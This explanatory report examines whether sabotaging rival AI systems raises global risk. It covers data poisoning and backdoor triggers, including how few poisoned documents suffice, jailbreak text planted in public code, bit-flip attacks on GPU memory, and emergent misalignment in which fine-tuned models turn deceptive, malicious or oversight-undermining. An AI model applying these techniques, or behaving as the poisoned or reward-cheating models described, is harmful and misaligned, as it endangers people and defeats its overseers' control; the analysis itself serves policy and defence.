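# Whether sabotaging a rival's AI systems makes everyone less safe

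## What counts as sabotaging an AI system and how it could endanger everyone

Sabotage of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is deliberate, usually covert action that makes a rival's system fail, work worse or do the wrong thing. States sabotaged each other's weapons programmes long before AI mattered. AI has become a target because armed forces now use it to read sensor data, recommend targets and plan operations, and because governments expect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, to shift the balance of power. An attack on such a system may deprive a rival of a dangerous capability, but it may also leave the rival with a powerful system that it can no longer rely on or control, which would endanger other countries as well.

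Suppose State A secretly corrupts the model that State B uses to identify incoming aircraft and missiles. A's agents slip altered images and radar tracks into the training data, so that the model mistakes A's strike aircraft for civilian traffic. If war comes, A can exploit a gap in B's defences that B does not know about. But A cannot be sure that the model will make only the intended mistake. It may also mistake airliners for bombers. B may then fire on an airliner from State C, a neutral country, or raise the alarm over an attack that nobody has launched. If A and B both have nuclear weapons, such a false alarm could endanger every country.

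Air defences have missed enemy missiles and shot down friendly aircraft without anyone sabotaging them. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two failures of the Patriot missile system. In 1991 a timing error in one battery's software kept it from intercepting a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members.

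The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), by the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti, urges the United States to deliberately do to its adversaries roughly what A does to B. The method, data poisoning, inserts chosen examples into training data to change what a model learns. One of Conti's examples is an enemy drone that misidentifies American vehicles. He acknowledges several risks. The adversary may keep using the damaged system, especially if it still destroys things, and may blame the United States if it then kills civilians. Other states may poison American models in return, and trust in AI may erode everywhere. He still thinks national security justifies the practice.

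### Sabotage, espionage and open attack

Espionage takes information and leaves the system as it was. *JP 3-12* (2018), the US military's joint doctrine for cyberspace operations, distinguishes espionage from sabotage under the names exploitation and attack. Exploitation covers getting into a network, mapping it and finding its weak points. Attack creates effects that the network's users will eventually notice. The two are harder to separate in practice, because exploitation also includes placing capabilities for later use. An intruder who came to read B's training data can often alter it the next day, and an engineer in B who discovers the intruder cannot quickly tell whether the aim was to read the data or alter it.

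*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, ranks the options against a rival's AI project from spying to open attack. Spies first learn what the project is doing. Insiders then tamper with the model or its data, or hackers covertly degrade the training so that the finished system performs poorly. If that fails, a state may launch a visible cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and the final step is a missile strike. The cyberattack is still sabotage, though barely disguised, while the missile strike is an act of war. Secrecy affects what happens next because a state knows what it has lost when its data centre is burning, but may go on trusting a model with a hidden fault.

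The distinction between denial, which stops a system from working, and corruption, which leaves it running but makes its behaviour or outputs wrong, matters more for safety. *JP 3-12* draws a close equivalent between degrading, disrupting or destroying a target and manipulating it, in which case the network "may appear to operate normally" until later effects reveal the interference. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) likewise separates an "availability breakdown" from an "integrity violation", in which a model produces the predictions that the attacker wants.

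*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reserves "model sabotage" for making a model less capable and uses "model subversion" for making it serve the attacker. Here sabotage covers both, though the two can differ in how easy they are to detect. Routine performance tests will tend to reveal a model that has simply become worse, but they can all miss a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

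If State A shuts down State B's identification model in a crisis, B's officers know at once. They fall back on older methods and perhaps put their forces on alert, and the danger is that they mistake the loss for the start of an attack. If A corrupts the model instead, nobody in B is alarmed, and the danger is that B acts on wrong information. Denying a rival one system can also cause errors in another. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes crisis wargames the center held in 2023. Some players worried that cutting a rival's communications would make its bad algorithms worse, because software without fresh data keeps giving advice based on stale data.

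Sabotage can damage an AI system's reliability or its operators' control over it. Reliability is how consistently the system does what its operators expect. Control is their ability to direct, correct and stop it. A model that mislabels one aircraft in ten is unreliable, but officers who notice can still switch it off. Engineers know loss of control best from misalignment, where a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. CNAS points out that greater capability helps an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one more harmful, because it gets better at the wrong task. CNAS also says that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. The more capable the system, the more it matters whether sabotage has damaged only its accuracy or also its operators' control.

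### How an AI system is built, and where an attacker can reach it

Developers of an AI system begin by collecting data, such as text, images, radar returns and past decisions. In training, a program runs through the data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. A large model has billions of weights or more, and training it requires specialised chips in data centres with a great deal of power and cooling. In deployment, the model receives new inputs from a user or a sensor and returns an answer. In most military uses, a person then decides what to do with that answer. Nobody writes the model's behaviour as instructions, so an engineer who suspects tampering cannot search the code for an altered line.

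Data is the easiest stage of AI development for an outsider to reach. Developers draw much of their early training material from the public internet, where anyone can plant text. Banerjee and Aarne cite a pseudonymous security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text into public code repositories. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on those repositories, and the text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Such an attacker cannot know whether the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. The smaller datasets used later to shape a model's conduct are mostly private, so a state generally needs an insider to poison them. An insider can also see how the filters work.

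Someone with access to the training system could replace the finished weights with a poisoned copy, or plant bugs that slow the work down. Saboteurs could also target hardware. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) lists backdoors that a supplier builds into components, interruptions in the supply of advanced chips, and attacks on a data centre's electricity or water.

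Once a model is deployed, an attacker can manipulate its inputs without altering the model. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in which one side set out decoy guns and false unit signatures. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified these as real and directed fire at them. Firing exposed that side's own guns, and it lost more than half of its firing units. China's military newspaper has argued for striking a rival's data, algorithms and computing power all at once. Decoys are a borderline case of sabotage because they make a system do the wrong thing but leave the model intact, so it works again once they are gone. But the effects of poisoned training data stay in the model, in peacetime as well as war.

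The people who use an AI system may be its most vulnerable part. The experts Kunertova consulted rated humans as more vulnerable than data or algorithms, and computing power as the least vulnerable. People fall for phishing, see what they expect to see, and lose skills when a machine does the work for them.

It is uncertain how much of this a state could do to a well-guarded rival. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it has not been established whether tampering with a model's development is feasible in practice, though researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Some researchers expect ordinary security to be enough to prevent such tampering. The DeepSeek episode shows that one outsider can get a crude trigger into a commercial model, but putting a chosen, lasting fault into a classified system trained on data the attacker has never seen is much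 harder.

### Three kinds of target

Battlefield and decision support systems are the most immediate targets. A decision support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions to human commanders. A corrupted drone does damage where it flies, but a corrupted decision support system can misdirect many units at once. The mistake will look like the commander's own judgement, because the software highlights some options and omits others.

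Nuclear command systems are the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders control nuclear forces. They differ from other targets because a single error could be enough to cause a catastrophe. CSIS warns states not to blind a nuclear-armed rival while attacking its algorithms, because doing so could set off an automated "dead hand" launch system like the one the Soviet Union developed.

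Frontier AI projects are the companies and government laboratories that build the most capable models. A state might attack one to keep a rival from gaining a decisive military advantage, or because it fears the rival will build a system nobody can control. Banerjee and Aarne thought state sabotage of AI capabilities was unlikely until AI became instrumental to weapons development, and plausible after that. Faults in a frontier model can also spread furthest, because the same model may write software for a bank, a ministry and an arms manufacturer.

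### How sabotage could raise or lower the danger

Sabotage raises the danger most directly when the corrupted system does harm while its owner still trusts it, as with State B's misdirected missile. Kunertova reports that decision-makers may rely more on compromised outputs when they are short of time. Kunertova also reports that foreign interference in complex systems is difficult to tell from an ordinary malfunction, which means officers may blame a strange reading on a software fault and not look for a saboteur.

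Successful sabotage can also mislead the saboteur. If A's leaders believe they have disabled B's defences, they may take risks in a crisis they would otherwise avoid. They cannot test the belief without revealing the operation, and B may have retrained the model since. Conti claims only that poisoning may raise the likelihood of misidentification. That is weak support for a decision to go to war, and a leader who is told that B's air defence is compromised may overlook the uncertainty.

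The victim's efforts to protect itself can also make mistakes harder to catch. A state that expects interference has reasons to give commanders authority in advance in case they lose contact with headquarters, to finish a project before anyone can sabotage it, and to hide the work. Some advice to governments already includes such measures. Kunertova recommends that NATO delegate command authority ahead of time for fast-moving situations and keep its sensitive AI opaque to adversaries, although she also wants to preserve accountability inside the alliance. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that a state seeking an AI monopoly might try to bury its data centres deep underground.

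Sabotage can also endanger everyone if B discovers it. B may retaliate, against A's AI or by other means, and may blame A for accidents A didn't cause. The sabotage may also spread beyond its target. Poisoned data in a public dataset can reach every developer who downloads it, including those in the state that planted it. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives in 2028 corrupting an American coding model so that it writes subtly insecure software. In their scenario, the developer finds out nine months later, when nobody can tell which code is safe, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies have to rebuild their systems.

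Sabotage could also make catastrophe less likely in two ways. First, it may remove or delay a harmful capability. If B's targeting software would have made a surprise attack feasible, a B that distrusts the software may postpone the attack or return to slower human judgement. Second, the threat of sabotage alone may deter a government from pursuing a reckless AI project that it expects rivals to wreck. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their proposed deterrence regime, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on this second idea.

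Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm that kills or permanently disempowers a substantial part of humanity. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) names four sources of it: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and the lasting entrenchment of a harmful order such as a global dictatorship. The paper also rates how high each risk would be in four possible futures. In one, states hold back AI by threatening sabotage. In another, governments regulate lightly. In a third, the United States races ahead with a national project, and in the fourth, countries build the means to stop frontier AI development and then use them.

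| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These are the judgements of two researchers who favour the halt, and nobody has measured any of them. How dangerous threatened sabotage looks depends heavily on the alternative. The researchers rate it as carrying less risk from runaway AI than light regulation, but more risk of war. They rate it no worse than a national project in any category, and worse than a halt in two.

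"Less safe" therefore has to mean less safe than if the rival had kept a working system, which depends on what the rival would have done with it. Suppose, using invented figures, that corrupting B's identification model adds a 1 in 100 chance of a war that begins with a false alarm. If a working model would have had a 3 in 100 chance of tempting B into an attack, and the sabotage removes that temptation, the danger has fallen. If B wanted the model just to tell airliners from bombers, the sabotage only adds risk. A may not know how B would use the model. State C's airliners fly through B's airspace in either case, but C has no say in A's decision.

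## How poisoned data and tampered hardware change what an AI system does

In the earlier example, State A wanted State B's identification model to make one particular mistake, but could not be sure it would make no others. Since 2025, researchers have measured how far such damage spreads. A saboteur can keep a fault fairly narrow by tying it to a rare trigger. But training a language model to do a single task badly sometimes makes it deceitful or malicious in unrelated conversations. Most hardware faults either barely change a model or damage it so badly that anyone would notice.

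### How poisoned examples become behaviour

After each example, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to bring the model's answer closer to the one in the dataset. The program cannot detect that A's agents have falsely labelled pictures of strike aircraft "civilian", so each of those pictures strengthens the model's link between the aircraft and that label. After enough of them, the model labels the aircraft "civilian" when one appears on B's sensors.

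The model learns whatever pattern fits the examples best, which may not be the pattern A had in mind. If most of the false pictures happen to show aircraft at dusk, the model may learn to treat anything that flies at dusk as civilian. To check for this in advance, A would have to train a copy of B's model on B's data, which it probably does not have.

A backdoor gives the saboteur more control. The poisoned examples all contain an unusual mark or phrase, called the trigger, while the rest of the training data is sound. A model that fits both kinds of example gives the wrong answer when the trigger is present and the right answer otherwise.

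Language models go through two main rounds of training, and an attacker may poison either. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, or word fragment, in a huge amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on far fewer examples so that it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests or does a specialised job.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier work on pretraining assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.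 Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and the rest on half or double that. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared.

A hundred poisoned documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size tested, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016 per cent. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data would have taken 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. The effect was also strong. The trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already indicates visibly degraded text.

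The same pattern held for subtler effects. The team resumed the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German at the trigger. They also fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights so that a trigger made it obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack on Llama. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger seldom set off either backdoor, and Llama's scores on standard tests of ability barely changed, which suggests that a saboteur could keep the damage contained.

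The gibberish result is weak evidence about subtler harm. A model needs no skill to produce random tokens, and the researchers chose this effect partly because they could measure it during pretraining. To make a planning model recommend a plausible but losing plan, an attacker would have to teach it to recognise a military situation and then write a convincing bad answer. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data, and they did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models undergo afterwards. Their largest model is also far smaller than today's frontier models. Still, the study undermines the belief that a large volume of clean data is enough to protect a large model.

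### When a narrow fault spreads

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result that bears directly on containment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and talked of taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

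How often it happened depends on the questions asked. The best-known rate, about 20 per cent, comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they drew out interesting behaviour, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6 per cent, which is the fairer estimate.

Betley's team also trained two control models. One was trained on the same requests with secure answers and did not become broadly misaligned. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the user in each example had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. It also seemed normal, so flawed code alone does not explain the change. The team hypothesized that the misaligned model had learned from an assistant whose conduct made sense only if it was malicious.

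In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on any of the wrong datasets, but not after training on the correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, so poisoned data that a human reviewer would miss is no less likely to cause misalignment beyond its own subject. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a model that reasons step by step before answering, when the researchers rewarded it for wrong answers.

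The OpenAI team then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a component that had responded, in ordinary text, mostly to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an undamaged GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in damaged models. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, including that character's other behaviour. This accounts well for the OpenAI results, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a newer benchmark, still lists as an open question why narrow training spreads so broadly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the spread as broad but uneven across questions.

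### Where the effect is weak

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models with public weights, the largest of which has 671 billion weights. Because any fine-tuning can erode a model's safety a little, they compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Only two of the 12 public models did so in both of their training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. One was DeepSeek-V3.1. When asked to complete a sentence that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them. In GPT-OSS-20B, a small public model from OpenAI, the copy trained on insecure code scored as better aligned than the copy trained on secure code.

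The misbehaviour also tended to appear late in training. In five of the seven training runs that produced it, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping early, after the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the task. For GPT-4o, making each adjustment to the weights smaller removed about three quarters of the misalignment. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable product of overtraining.

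That conclusion fits code better than other subjects. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on their benchmark, and stopping training early could not prevent this without losing more than a tenth of task performance. Part of this result is an artefact, because the benchmark and the bad advice both concern harm and safety. But seven of the 12 also became less truthful in general. Larger models were damaged more in both subjects, with a correlation between size and damage of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medicine. Few of the models had more than 200 billion weights, so the trend is a weak guide to frontier models, though it gives no reason to expect them to be immune.

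### What a saboteur would get

Suppose A wants only to make B's coding model write programs that are slightly easier to hack. A would rarely supply the whole fine-tuning set, so its poisoned examples would be mixed with good ones. Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment appeared only once about 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code in the training data was bad. On those figures, A could add a modest amount of insecure code and make B's model write insecure code without making it broadly misaligned.

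Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained OpenAI models on mixtures of good and bad data, then asked the usual test questions both in their ordinary form and with a cue that recalled the bad data, such as an instruction to write the answer as Python code.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with a cue |
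|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, the rest good conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, the rest good conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that users had requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, the rest safe recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

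Some misalignment remained even when only 5 per cent of the data was insecure code. The teaching result also weakens one of Betley's original controls, although GPT-4o showed almost no misalignment in that case.

This means that B's coding model might behave well in conversation but badly when its work looks like programming, which is most of what B uses it for. It is uncertain how much harm would follow, because the experiments graded answers to questions, such as a menacing sentence inside a Python template, rather than actions, such as attacking servers. But if B lets the model act on its own inside government networks, a general tendency to deceive could do more damage than the security flaws A paid for.

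Whether the fault stays narrow also depends on how B trains its models. If B stops training early, its model can learn most of the flawed coding but little of the broader malicious behavior. B's good practice would then limit the harm from A's sabotage without B knowing about it. If B trains for longer, the damage may spread beyond coding. A cannot control which of these happens and may never find out.

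The effects on targeting systems are harder to judge, because none of these studies used military data. An image model that only sorts aircraft hasn't learned to imitate different kinds of people, so its errors would spread to inputs that look similar, as in the dusk example. A decision support system built on a language model is more worrying. Training it to recommend the wrong targets would resemble training a model to give reckless medical advice, since both concern harm to people, where the effect was most consistent. Proposals to poison military AI, such as Conti's, deal with systems that misidentify vehicles, and the language-model experiments are only loosely relevant to those.

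### Flipping a single bit

An attacker can alter a finished model while it sits in memory, without touching its training data. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. Very rapid access to one row of cells can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Engineers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, for years in the memory of ordinary processors. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced it on a standalone graphics processor, or GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. They used Nvidia's A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out.

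Researchers attacked five image-recognition models that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Flipping one bit cut the models' average accuracy from 71.26 per cent to 0.08 per cent, slightly below the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing.

One bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. These models kept each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *F*. For ordinary values the weight equals

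±2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024).

Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to *E*, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates the calculations that follow. Changing a fraction bit alters the weight only slightly, and when the researchers flipped two fraction bits, accuracy barely changed.

In these tests, a bit flip either wrecked the model or did almost nothing. Wrecking a model counts as denial, because its operators will notice within minutes. Corruption would require a lasting error that the attacker chooses and the operators are unlikely to notice. Earlier research on ordinary processors suggests that bit flips can plant a backdoor, but *GPUHammer* did not attempt this.

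The attack needed favourable conditions. The attacker had to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share hardware. The same methods produced no bit flips on two other Nvidia chips, including the A100, which is built for data centres. The researchers had also switched off error correction, which uses spare bits to repair single flips. Turning it on slowed AI tasks by 3 to 10 per cent and used about 6.5 per cent of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026), a later attack on the same card, reports that two cloud providers leave error correction off by default.

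Error correction is no longer a complete defense. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused about 114,000 bit flips per gigabyte on an A6000, compared with 16 in the 2025 study. They could crash the card about once an hour with error correction on, and also showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator-level control of the machine. Someone with that control could tamper with far more than a single weight. But the four cards they tested were all workstation models, and attacking a military network closed to outside users would still require an insider or an earlier break-in.

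### Errors that nobody notices

Hardware also fails without an attacker. A worn or defective chip can return a wrong result without signaling an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. This happens regularly in large training runs. Meta reported that it caused six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, and Google estimated that it occurred every week or two during training of its Gemini models.

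For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud company had withdrawn from service, and trained identical models on them and on sound machines. In the worst case, the faults distorted the calculated adjustment to the weights by 5.1 per cent. During pretraining, the loss, the error score that engineers watch, looked the same on faulty and sound machines even as the models' weights drifted apart.

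Most of this drift was harmless. When the team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the sound machine's. Their answers differed from the sound version's no more than if the team had shuffled the training examples. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model scored zero on a reading test where the sound version scored 91 per cent. The same machine produced a normal model for a mathematics test.

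The loss can mislead engineers in another way. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, inserted errors into different parts of two small language models. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words matter to the current one disturbed the loss only modestly at the time, but left the largest lasting damage. Errors elsewhere caused bigger jumps in the loss that faded as training continued. An engineer who investigates only the big jumps would therefore miss the errors that do the most lasting damage.

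Random faults of this kind would help a saboteur more by wasting a rival's time than by corrupting its AI system, since nobody can steer them towards a chosen mistake. Engineers expect some machines to fail, so they may replace a tampered one without suspecting an intruder, much as the Stuxnet malware in Iran's uranium plant was mistaken for equipment trouble. The studies demonstrate only natural faults, so sabotage disguised as them remains a possibility.

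### Alleged back doors in chips

A manufacturer could in principle build the fault into the chip. In the best-known recent accusation, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain what it called back-door security risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location-tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The regulator published no technical evidence. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no back doors, kill switches or spyware.

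The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A location check cannot change what a model computes. A remote shutdown switch could stop the model from running, but corrupting its output would take a circuit that altered the chip's results. China's public complaint about Nvidia's H20 chip concerned tracking and shutdown, and nobody has publicly demonstrated either in that chip.

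In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server boards made by the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, and no one has publicly produced such a chip. Accusations like this are hard to disprove because a modern processor has billions of transistors and its maker keeps much of the design secret. A government that depends on a rival's chips may therefore act on suspicion alone.

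### Finding and repairing the damage

Ordinary testing would catch the ruined image models at once, but even tests designed to find dangerous behaviour can miss a backdoor. CNAS cites an Anthropic experiment with "sleeper agent" models, which behaved normally until a particular cue appeared. They passed standard safety evaluations, and safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, even when it included inputs designed to provoke it.

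Screening the data first will not catch everything either. Dubiński and colleagues describe an experiment in which 90 harmless-looking answers, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The researchers mixed these with 3,000 ordinary examples. GPT-4.1 then took on Hitler's identity and became broadly misaligned, but only when a prompt used the unusual formatting of the 90 answers. A reviewer reading the answers one at a time would have had no reason to reject any.

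Looking inside a model can reveal a fault before behavioural tests do. When only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, Wang and colleagues' behavioural tests still showed no misalignment, but the component they had linked to dubious characters had become more active. However, they knew what kind of fault they were looking for and had the undamaged model for comparison. B would need a trusted earlier copy of its own model to make the same comparison, and might still miss an unfamiliar kind of fault.

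Retraining gives mixed results. In the OpenAI study, 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that 6,000 insecure ones had caused, and even good health advice left only 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. But Dubiński and colleagues found that after training on 10,000 good conversations, a damaged GPT-4o seemed sound on ordinary questions but still gave misaligned answers about once in 250 times when the question evoked programming. That rate is much lower than the damaged model's, but it may still be too high for a system that answers thousands of questions a day about military software.

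Another remedy, inoculation prompting, changes the instructions during training so that the bad behaviour looks requested. Developers hope this will keep the model from adopting the behaviour in general. In the Hitler experiment, the technique cut the share of answers in which the model called itself Hitler from 31 per cent to almost none in most training runs. When the researchers repeated the inoculating instruction later, the share rose to nearly 100 per cent. Even some instructions with the opposite meaning brought the behaviour back.

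Much of the disagreement over repair is about whether a treatment has removed a fault or only suppressed it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that stopping training early removed the problem in one model but only hid it in another. To tell which has happened, engineers have to try inputs that resemble the poisoned data, because repeating the tests the model has just learned to pass cannot distinguish the two. This is difficult if they do not know what the poisoned data was.

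Hardware faults are easier to repair than poisoned data if engineers catch them in time. Reloading a model from a sound stored copy undoes a bit flip in memory. Errors during training are worse, because they pass into the weights, but engineers can detect them by repeating a calculation and comparing the results. Xia and colleagues protected two models of about a billion weights or fewer by repeating the most sensitive calculations and monitoring the rest, which increased running time by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, redid the latest training step whenever an adjustment looked suspicious, and limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. These methods don't work for poisoned data, because the computer has made no error and repeating the calculation gives the same result.

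The most reliable way to repair a poisoned model is to go back to a version from before the tampering and retrain it on data the developer trusts. To do this, the developer must know when the tampering happened and which data it affected. CNAS therefore argues that testing a model's outputs is not enough for high-stakes use, and that the model's operators also need to know what happened during training.

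Even then, B may not be able to tell sabotage from its own mistakes. CNAS points out that training can produce misalignment without any adversary, and that many of the same tools detect both sabotage and accidental misalignment. In the OpenAI study, when researchers trained a model in a way that let it cheat on real programming tasks, it became more deceptive and more inclined to undermine oversight, though nobody had poisoned its data. The component associated with dubious characters became more active in that model too. An engineer in B who found the same signs would know that something had gone wrong in training, but not whether A was responsible. B might accuse A of planting a fault that B's own reward scheme had produced, or spend months revising the reward scheme while A's poison stayed in the dataset.

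## What corrupted military AI does in war and who answers for it

An officer who relies on an AI model in a war may have only minutes to decide whether to believe it, while an engineer who suspects that something went wrong in training can withdraw the same model and spend weeks looking for the cause. If the officer trusts a wrong answer, the resulting strike may kill people neither army meant to kill, and each side can then blame the other.

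### From a false label to a strike

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how an army might use such software to choose targets. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets. For each target, it shows a confidence level, the sources and an estimate of the civilian harm a strike would cause. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target seems about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in the area. The only munition available has a larger blast, so the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the added danger to civilians against the risk that the target escapes.

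Suppose State A has poisoned the image model at the start of this process so that it mistakes buses for missile launchers, because A wants State B to waste its munitions. The model identifies six launchers at a bus depot. The software detects military radio traffic nearby and moves the depot up the list. Its estimate of civilian harm is low because it is calculated for a launcher site, where few civilians would be expected. The officers who review the strike see a high ranking, a high confidence level and a low estimate of harm. All three depend on the same mistake, even though they seem to confirm one another.

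An analyst who opens the satellite image may well see buses and stop the strike. A drone sent to the depot could also reveal the mistake, as long as its pictures do not go through the same model. The commander and the lawyer are less likely to catch it, since they weigh figures the software has already calculated. If A has falsified the image itself, even the analyst will see launchers.

B is least likely to catch an error that makes the software ignore something. If the model labels A's strike aircraft as civilian traffic, the software raises no alarm and gives officers no recommendation to review. An officer would have to notice the aircraft on another sensor, or question the unusual number of airliners flying that night. Holding fire spares people B might have shot at by mistake, but it also leaves B's cities open to A's bombers.

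Time pressure makes these errors harder to catch. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that operators check less when software merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation. The Israeli research institute INSS (2026) notes that people who use a poisoned system may see only the effects of the manipulation. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) argues that AI-assisted targeting can leave people formally involved while eroding the judgement that the law requires of them.

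The Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to require a named person who is accountable for each engagement, and a careful review of every AI-generated target at every stage. Naming a person would give investigators someone to question. The reviews would prevent mistakes only if reviewers had evidence from outside the system and time to examine it, but armies adopt these systems largely to save time. The technical failures in the memo come from experiments, so it is uncertain how often they would lead to a wrongful strike in combat.

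Bad data can also cause targeting errors without sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that errors from outdated data can pass directly into decisions to use force. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, reportedly involved outdated data rather than sabotage, but its cause is not officially settled.

### Conti's case for poisoning

Conti, the US Army lawyer who wants the United States to poison its adversaries' military AI, sees such errors as an opportunity. In his Lieber Institute article he argues that poisoning costs the attacker little, while the victim must spend heavily to detect and repair it. He would start the poisoning before any war. Title 50 of the US Code lets the president authorise covert action, which the government does not openly acknowledge, by issuing a formal finding and notifying Congress. Intelligence agencies could then recruit an engineer inside the rival's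 programme, which Conti considers the riskiest method but the most likely to succeed. They could also add small distortions over a long period, so that no single change stands out.

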